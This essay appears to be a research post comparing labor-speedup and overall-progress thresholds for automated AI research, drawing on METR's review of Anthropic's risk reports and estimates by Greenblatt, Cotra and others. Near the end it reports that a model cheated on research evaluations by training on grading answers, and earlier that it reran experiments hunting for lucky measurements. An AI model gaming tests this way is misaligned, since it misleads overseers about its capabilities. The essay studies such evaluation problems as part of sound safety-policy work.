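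METR might have settled part of this by checking how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped the planned check midway, before METR reached any conclusion. Anthropic plans to place independent evaluators from several organizations inside the company and let them monitor figures like these. Monthly figures for experiment compute since early 2025 would be enough to test Tadepalli's explanation.

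METR did not foresee a significant shortage of experiment compute in the next twelve months. Lorica takes this to mean that nothing obvious would stop progress from accelerating further. Tadepalli thinks Anthropic expects no shortage because it can keep adding compute. If so, the finding doesn't show that faster researchers could continue to speed up progress with the chips they already have.

### What labor speedup would fit

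In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates the labor speedup needed for AI to have doubled Anthropic's overall progress. Cotra is a METR researcher who did not work on the assessment or see the redacted parts. She uses the same steps as Greenblatt and assumes that labor and experiment compute are equally important.

To double overall progress, software progress must be perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra widens this range to 2 to 3 because the size of the speedup and AI's share of it are uncertain. With equal exponents, the labor speedup is the square of the software speedup, or 4 to 9 times. Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 lowers this to 3.5 to 7.4 times.

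Cotra then allows for diminishing returns over several months of faster progress and settles on a serial speedup of about 10. With the usual exponent for larger teams, Anthropic would need about 27 times as many people to match that speedup, and Cotra doubts that any amount of hiring would be enough.

Anthropic's staff informally report that internal models speed them up by about 12 times. Cotra finds the match surprisingly good, but it is weak support because the March survey answer of four was probably well above the true serial speedup, and the informal answer of 12 is likely to be too high as well.

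The spring estimates also make it hard to attribute the whole year's acceleration to AI. Greenblatt's estimated labor speedup of 1.55 for April would make overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast. According to Mowshowitz, he had expected AI to make progress 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast in 2026. If AI's effect was that small in April, it could not have kept progress at 1.9 times the old pace since October 2025. Either AI was already much more useful in the spring than Greenblatt thought, or other factors caused a large part of the early acceleration. METR's view of late 2025 supports the second possibility.

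By the autumn, a larger role for AI is easier to believe. Suppose staff exaggerated the gain from AI by the same proportion in the autumn as in March:

- In March they reported a speedup of 4, which is a gain of 3. Greenblatt's 1.55 is a gain of 0.55, so they overstated the gain by a factor of about 5.5.
- In the autumn they reported 12, which is a gain of 11. Dividing it by 5.5 gives a gain of 2 and a labor speedup of 3.
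- With Greenblatt's numbers, a labor speedup of 3 makes overall progress about 1.55 times as fast.
- For progress to be twice as fast, Anthropic would also need about twice as much experiment compute as its old trend would have provided.

In this example, labor accounts for about two thirds of the acceleration in software progress and compute for one third. The numbers are rough, but they show that METR's estimate does not require a labor speedup of 10. Tadepalli's account requires an even smaller one, because a labor speedup of 2.5 would double overall progress if experiment compute grew in step with labor. Kwa had already estimated a speedup of that size in July.

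A labor speedup of 10 with little extra compute and a labor speedup of 3 with twice the compute would look the same on the AECI. If Anthropic needed the speedup of 10 to double its progress, further gains from AI will have a fairly small effect on progress unless they are very large. If it needed only a speedup of 3 along with more chips, the supply of chips may matter as much as the next model.

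### Whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold

Anthropic's public position changed several times between August and November. In its August Risk Report, the company said AI-assisted research was significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, and acknowledged growing uncertainty about the risks, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

The private version, which METR could read, was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2, as Brinsa reports. METR calculated from numbers in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". This seems right, because the uncertainty was too large to distinguish 1.97 from 2.03, and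 readers of the public report could have thought that Anthropic was comfortably below its threshold.

The models that Anthropic had on July 15 may therefore have crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 5, 2026) considers it plausible that they had passed what METR calls the early warning threshold. METR still agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from these models was low. In May, METR had been more critical of Anthropic's reasoning and found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion.

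In early November, Anthropic wrote in its share prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 6, Cotra concluded from METR's assessment and the text of the policy that Anthropic had already crossed it. Progress on the AECI had roughly doubled, and AI automation was plausibly responsible.

Cotra's conclusion about the cause would probably hold even if Tadepalli's objection is correct. The policy only requires that automation could plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and 44% is arguably substantial. The evidence that the speedup has reached 2 is weaker. METR's main estimate is slightly below 2, its estimate with all developers' models is far below 2, and its baseline may be slower than the one the policy specifies. But the policy also covers a doubling that Anthropic expects, so a measured speedup of 1.9 that is still rising can be enough.

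Anthropic reached the same conclusion about the company as a whole in its amended prospectus of November 10, but not about Claude Mythos 5.2, which it had released alongside Claude Fable 5.2. The conclusion rested partly on expected progress, so Anthropic could reach it without first determining whether the past year's speedup was 1.9 or 2.1.

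## Which quantity a threshold should use

Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had met its threshold on overall progress, while estimates of how much AI had sped up its researchers still ranged from about 2.5 to 10 times. The company would probably have met a labor threshold earlier if it had set one at a speedup of 2. In other circumstances, a company could cross a progress threshold first, or cross only one of the two. The better choice depends on which dangers the company is preparing for and how much time it needs.

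### Where the two thresholds disagree

Suppose a company crosses a labor threshold when AI makes its research staff twice as fast, and a progress threshold when its AI capabilities advance twice as fast overall. Software normally accounts for two thirds of the company's progress, and growth in training compute accounts for the rest. In the table, experiment compute is measured relative to its usual growth, because the company needs that growth just to keep its normal pace.

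| What happens | Labor speedup | Software speedup | Overall speedup | Over the labor threshold? | Over the progress threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI makes researchers 10 times faster, with no extra chips | 10 | 1.8 | 1.5 | Yes | No |
| Experiment compute is 5 times its trend, with no help from AI | 1 | 2.1 | 2.0 with larger training runs | No | Yes |
| Experiment compute triples at the company whose researchers are 10 times faster | 10 | 4.6 | 3.4 | Yes, since before the new chips | Yes |
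| AI makes researchers 2.1 times faster, but training compute stops growing | 2.1 | 1.5 | 1.0 | Yes | No |

The rows with a labor speedup of 10 assume that labor and experiment compute are complements, with equal weights and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. The other two rows use Greenblatt's exponents of 0.55 and 0.45.

With researchers ten times faster and no extra chips, the software speedup is 1 / (0.5/10 + 0.5/1), or about 1.8, close to the ceiling of 2. The company would have good reason to prepare even though it could truthfully report that progress had not doubled. In the earlier biological weapons example, the dangerous models were three years away and the defense took two years to build. At about 1.5 times the normal pace, the models would arrive after 23 months, slightly before the defense. A thief with more chips could also get much more out of a stolen copy than the company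 gets from the original.

With five times the usual experiment compute, software progress would be about 2.1 times as fast (5^0.45) without any help from AI. A company with a huge new data center would presumably train larger models too. If its training compute grew ninefold in a year instead of threefold, the overall pace of progress would double. Anthropic's current threshold would not apply, because automation has to account for a substantial part of the doubling. That makes sense if the worry is AI improving itself, since more compute alone would not make progress keep accelerating. But dangerous models would arrive just as early as if AI had caused the speedup, so the company should at least test its models more often and bring forward its other safeguards.

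If experiment compute triples while researchers are ten times faster, the software speedup rises from 1.8 to 1 / (0.5/10 + 0.5/3), or 4.6. Without AI, tripling experiment compute would have given a speedup of only 1.5. The company might not have to buy more chips. If it used a fifth of its compute for experiments, it could triple that share by reassigning chips that serve customers.

The company would then cross the progress threshold without a new model, and its assessment process might not detect this. Under the rules in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, Anthropic publishes regular risk reports and adds a discussion when it releases a significantly more capable model, but it doesn't have to add one when it receives more chips. This case is a strong argument for a labor threshold, because the company could have known months earlier what extra chips would do.

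When training compute stops growing, a labor speedup of 2.1 is just enough to keep overall progress at its normal pace. Other dangers then arrive on the usual schedule and do not require earlier safeguards. But the company has to supervise much more AI-assisted research, and overall progress will rise to 1.3 times its normal pace once training compute starts growing again. In this case, a labor threshold would be useful as a warning but not as a reason to stop.

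### The case for a labor threshold

A labor speedup depends mostly on the AI itself, while a progress speedup also depends on how many chips the company has and how much of its progress comes from larger training runs. Greenblatt therefore used labor speedup to define the capability levels in *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration*. A "3x AI" gives an AI company a serial labor speedup of 3, compared with the same employees using only the AI that was public in January 2023. Under this definition, the company may spend as much on running the AI as on salaries, and its staff get about six months to learn to use it.

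| Level | Greenblatt's description | Guess at the overall progress speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 3x AI | About as smart as a weak junior engineer, but faster, more persistent and far more knowledgeable | 1.6 (1.4 to 1.8) |
| 10x AI | About as smart as a median engineer at a top AI company, with the same advantages | 3.2 (2.8 to 4.6) |
| Top-human-expert-dominating AI | Better than top experts at virtually all remote work, at least twice as fast, and at most 5 times as expensive | Very unclear, perhaps 15 |
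| Very generally superhuman AI | Far more capable than people at virtually all cognitive work | None |

Greenblatt later wished he had added a level for AI that can fully automate AI research, which would probably come before AI that beats top experts at everything.

The conversion from labor speedup to overall progress speedup depends heavily on compute. Greenblatt guesses that a 10x AI makes overall progress 3.2 times as fast, his later formula gives 2.7, and the company with no extra chips gets 1.5. The AI is equally capable in all of these cases, so the labor speedup is more informative about how well a company has to protect a model from thieves and how much damage the model could do by sabotaging research.

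An equally serious problem is that the same speedup in overall progress can come from different labor speedups. The doubling at Anthropic could reflect a labor speedup of about 10, as Cotra estimates, or one of about 3 with more experiment compute. On Greenblatt's scale, a speedup of 10 would correspond to an AI about as smart as a median engineer at a top company, and a speedup of 3 to one about as smart as a weak junior engineer there. A company that announces a doubling of progress therefore tells outsiders little about what its models can do.

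Labor speedups may also carry over to other fields. Greenblatt expects roughly the same speedup in any research that people can do entirely in software, if its results are as easy to measure as those of AI research and developers have trained the AI for it as thoroughly. This is useful because Anthropic's threshold also covers fields such as energy and robotics. A speedup of overall AI progress does not carry over in the same way, because it includes the effect of larger training runs.

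A labor threshold would also give an earlier warning. Under Greenblatt's conversion, doubling researchers' speed makes overall progress only 1.3 times as fast, and doubling overall progress takes a labor speedup of 5.3. The gain from AI (the labor speedup minus 1) has to grow from 1 to 4.3 between those points, which is about 2.1 doublings. With Kokotajlo's doubling time of five months, a company would cross a labor threshold of 2 about ten months before a progress threshold of 2. If the gain doubled every two months, as it did in Anthropic's own surveys, the gap would be only about four months.

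Companies can also measure labor speedup sooner than overall progress speedup. Anthropic first made Mythos Preview widely available to its staff on February 24, 2026, and asked them about their productivity in March. When it published the system card on April 7, it could not yet observe how the model would affect later models. The early answers might have been too low, since staff had used the model for only a few weeks rather than the six months in Greenblatt's definition.

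### Objections to a labor threshold

Measurement is the weakest part of this case. Nobody has directly measured a labor speedup at an AI company, and METR found that staff surveys provide little evidence about risk. A threshold of 2 would fall between Anthropic's survey answer of 4 and Greenblatt's estimate of 1.55, so whether the company had crossed it would depend on which figure was used.

A labor threshold can also cause false alarms. Taken at face value, the staff survey for Claude Opus 4.6 would have put Anthropic over a threshold of 2, although METR agreed that the risk from that model was very low. If the threshold had required expensive safeguards, Anthropic would have paid for them too early and might then have been tempted to weaken the threshold.

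Even the definition is hard to make precise. A commenter on Greenblatt's post pointed out that companies use AI to generate training data and grade answers when they train reasoning models. Without older AI models, employees working twice as fast might still not have been able to build reasoning models, in which case those older models would have counted as more than 2x AIs under the original definition. Greenblatt replied that he meant only work that employees would otherwise do or typically do.

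The narrower definition has the opposite problem, since a company that relied only on a labor threshold could miss a sharp acceleration in AI progress. An AI might be mediocre at employees' usual work but so good at mass-producing practice tasks for training new models that progress accelerates sharply anyway. The commenter thought this unlikely in the short term.

Labor speedups can rise abruptly too. If people still have to do a tenth of the work, labor can't become more than ten times as fast, however good AI is at the rest, and halving the human share doubles that limit. Chan and colleagues warn that automating a final bottleneck, such as choosing the direction of research, could greatly accelerate progress while barely changing most measures of automation. In that case, a labor threshold might give much less than ten months of warning.

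### The case for a progress threshold

Most of the dangers that a safety framework covers depend on when certain capabilities arrive, and the pace of overall progress directly determines that timing. A company can use test scores it already has to see that its models are improving twice as fast, without knowing the elasticity of substitution. Outsiders can check some of those scores.

In April, Anthropic added the argument that if overall progress has not sped up, the company can be reasonably sure that AI has not sped it up. It therefore only has to investigate the causes when it finds an acceleration.

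This argument works only if nothing else has slowed progress. If training compute stops growing, for example, progress could look normal even though AI is making research much faster, and the company would wrongly rule out any effect. Research that gets harder more quickly than usual could hide AI's help in the same way. The argument also covers only past models, because the newest model has not yet had time to affect progress.

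The first time Anthropic used the measurement, it ruled nothing out, because progress had sped up in the period before Mythos Preview and the company had to look for the cause. It interviewed the people involved, who confirmed that the main advances had come without significant help from AI. Anthropic called this its most direct evidence but also the hardest to support in public, because the details were secret, though it gave more detail to outside reviewers. A progress threshold may therefore be easy for outsiders to check only until progress speeds up, which is when they most need to check it.

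Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview was below the threshold mainly from daily use of the model, not from measured progress. The model did not seem close to replacing the company's researchers, especially senior ones. In one example, it ran about 160 extra experiments, mostly repeats of the same code in search of a lucky measurement. Anthropic argued that a dramatic acceleration would require AI that could replace many senior researchers or that had extreme skill in a few core areas, which would be obvious.

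Events over the next seven months count against this argument. If METR's autumn assessment is right, AI can greatly speed up progress well before it can replace senior staff, so a company has to measure speed as well as replacement.

The main objection to a progress threshold is that the warning comes late, which matters more when progress is fast. METR concluded on November 5 that the models Anthropic had on July 15 might already have crossed the threshold. If progress was twice as fast as normal between those dates, the delay of almost four months allowed more than seven months of normal progress.

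### Whether the cause should matter

Anthropic wants its threshold to detect only the feedback loop in which AI improves AI, not the effects of extra staff or chips. This avoids false alarms when a company opens a new data center, but it could make a company wait too long.

In Kwa's scenario, a company that counted only AI's effect on labor would report a speedup of 2, though its research was 5.1 times as fast as before. The remaining factor of 2.55 (8^0.45) comes from eightfold growth in compute over two years. But Kwa estimates that compute triples every year, so it would grow ninefold in that time anyway, and software progress would be only about twice as fast as usual.

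The figure of 5.1 would be right if the company got eight times as much experiment compute on top of its usual growth. With training compute growing as usual, overall progress would then be about 3.7 times as fast. An eightfold increase is extreme, but a smaller one is plausible because faster researchers make extra chips more valuable.

Anthropic's July wording handles this better than a strict count of AI's share, because it only requires AI to be a plausible cause of a substantial part of the doubling. In Kwa's extreme case, the company would cross the threshold well before AI's own contribution reached 2x.

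It would be better still to match each safeguard to the cause of the speedup. Protection against biological weapons has to be ready sooner whenever models improve faster, so a company should not need to prove that AI caused the speedup. Closer monitoring of AI agents that do research is necessary only if they do a lot of the research labor. A single threshold with a condition about the cause is slightly wrong for both safeguards.

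### Using both thresholds

A company could treat a labor speedup of 2 as an early warning and a doubling of overall progress as the deadline for having its full safeguards ready. The early warning might require it to start building stronger security, run more frequent tests and arrange an outside review. These steps are useful even after a false alarm, so it matters less that labor estimates are unreliable.

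A labor speedup of 2 is also a good warning threshold because it doesn't depend on the disputed elasticity. In every version of the formula in this debate, speeding up researchers while experiment compute stays the same speeds up software progress by at most the same factor. Overall progress speeds up by even less if training compute stays on its trend. A labor speedup below 2 therefore can't double overall progress. If software accounts for two thirds of normal progress, doubling overall progress takes a labor speedup of at least 2.5.

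Anthropic could have used this argument in April. If the true labor speedup was 1.55, as Greenblatt estimated, AI's help with labor could not have made overall progress more than 1.4 times as fast, whatever the elasticity. The company would have needed a more careful labor estimate, but would not have had to rely on an unpublished elasticity.

OpenAI already combines a labor threshold with a progress threshold, but its High and Critical levels are too far apart to work well together. They correspond to labor speedups of roughly 1.6x and 34x. If the gain from AI doubled every five months, a company would reach Critical almost two and a half years after High. A threshold at doubled progress would fill much of this gap.

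The discussion below *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* includes a threshold that combines the two quantities differently. A company would cross it if AI doubled the speed of work that people would otherwise do, or if overall progress became more than 1.5 times as fast, perhaps regardless of the cause. All four companies in the table would cross it, and so would a company whose AI was poor at ordinary research work but very good at producing training tasks, once overall progress sped up enough.

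This either/or threshold would cause more false alarms than Anthropic's, since a large data center could be enough to cross it. But a progress speedup of 1.5 is also the point at which the safety margin disappears in the biological weapons example. Anthropic's estimate reached 1.5 by about the end of September, some six weeks before the company announced that it had met its threshold. It seems sensible to investigate and prepare when the proposed threshold is crossed, but the threshold seems too sensitive to justify stopping development.

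Davidson's threshold on software progress is a compromise between labor and overall progress. It is less misleading than overall progress when training compute stops growing. If researchers became 5.3 times as fast during such a pause, software progress would be 2.5 times as fast, above his warning threshold of 2, while overall progress would be only 1.7 times as fast. But at the company with researchers ten times faster and no extra chips, software progress would be 1.8 times as fast, still below the threshold.

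He proposes a separate remedy for that problem in the note for Forethought, where he wants companies to predict how fast they would progress if they put everything into improving capabilities, or if they trained a model with ten times more compute. A company could similarly estimate each quarter what would happen if it tripled its experiment compute. If it predicted a software speedup of 4.6, it would know about the danger before it reallocated any chips. Anthropic's policy allows for such predictions, because its threshold also covers an expected doubling.

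Davidson also suggests a speed limit. A company would work out how fast it could advance while its tests, outside reviews and other precautions still kept up, and would promise not to go faster. He would allow an exception if keeping the promise made the company fall behind a demonstrably less cautious competitor. A speed limit applies whatever causes the faster progress, so it suits the company with the new data center. It could be hard to keep, since most companies would probably consider at least one competitor less cautious.

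None of these designs deals fully with a sudden jump in AI's abilities. Tests of research tasks are the usual backup, but the existing ones are becoming too easy. On all the open-ended tasks that Anthropic reported, Mythos Preview passed the levels that the company equates with four and eight hours of expert work. Anthropic concluded that the tests could no longer show that a model was below the threshold. The model also cheated in new ways, including by training a forecasting system on the answers used for grading, though Anthropic excluded such attempts from the scores.

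### What companies would have to report

Combined thresholds require separate figures for labor, compute and software progress. In March 2026, Chan and colleagues proposed 14 metrics for tracking the automation of AI research and its effects. Six of them are directly relevant to choosing between labor speedup and overall progress speedup.

| Metric | What it could show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
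| Yearly fall in the compute needed for a fixed test score | Software progress | Does not show the cause |
| Staff surveys | Labor speedup | Subjective |
| How researchers spend their time | Which work AI has taken over | Time is a poor guide to the value of work |
| Number and seniority of researchers | Growth in human labor | Hiring changes for many other reasons |
| Compute used for each activity | Growth in experiment and training compute, and use of AI agents | Companies may define the activities differently |
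| Compute as a share of research spending | A shift from people to chips | Also rises with chip prices and larger training runs |

Together, these figures could distinguish the companies in the first table. At a company that bought many more chips, software progress and experiment compute would rise, but staff would report no new help from AI. At a company whose training compute stopped growing, overall progress would look normal, but software progress and reported productivity would both be up. At a company whose researchers were ten times faster, staff would report large productivity gains but software progress would rise only modestly, which would suggest that extra chips could have a big effect.

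Headcount needs particular care. Chan and colleagues expect human labor to become more valuable until automation is complete, so a company could keep hiring researchers while automating their work, right up to the point where AI replaced them.

Most of the metrics also describe automation that has already happened, so they have some of the same delay as a progress threshold. Compute figures could be available sooner than the rest, since companies plan large training runs months ahead and already track their chips closely.

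Companies would be reluctant to publish those figures, which reveal how much compute a company has and how well it uses it. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could collect such data confidentially, perhaps as totals for the whole industry. But governments would need figures for each company, because totals could hide the fact that one company had crossed its threshold. If one of five equally large companies doubled its pace and the other four carried on as before, average progress would be only 1.2 times as fast.

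Someone would also need to check the figures, since a company might understate automation to avoid government intervention. METR's work at Anthropic is the closest existing model. METR could freely publish its overall conclusions about risk, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind them. An outside reviewer could announce that a company had crossed a labor or progress threshold without revealing the company's research secrets. The public, which has to trust the company's judgment under the current policy, would have to trust the reviewer's instead.
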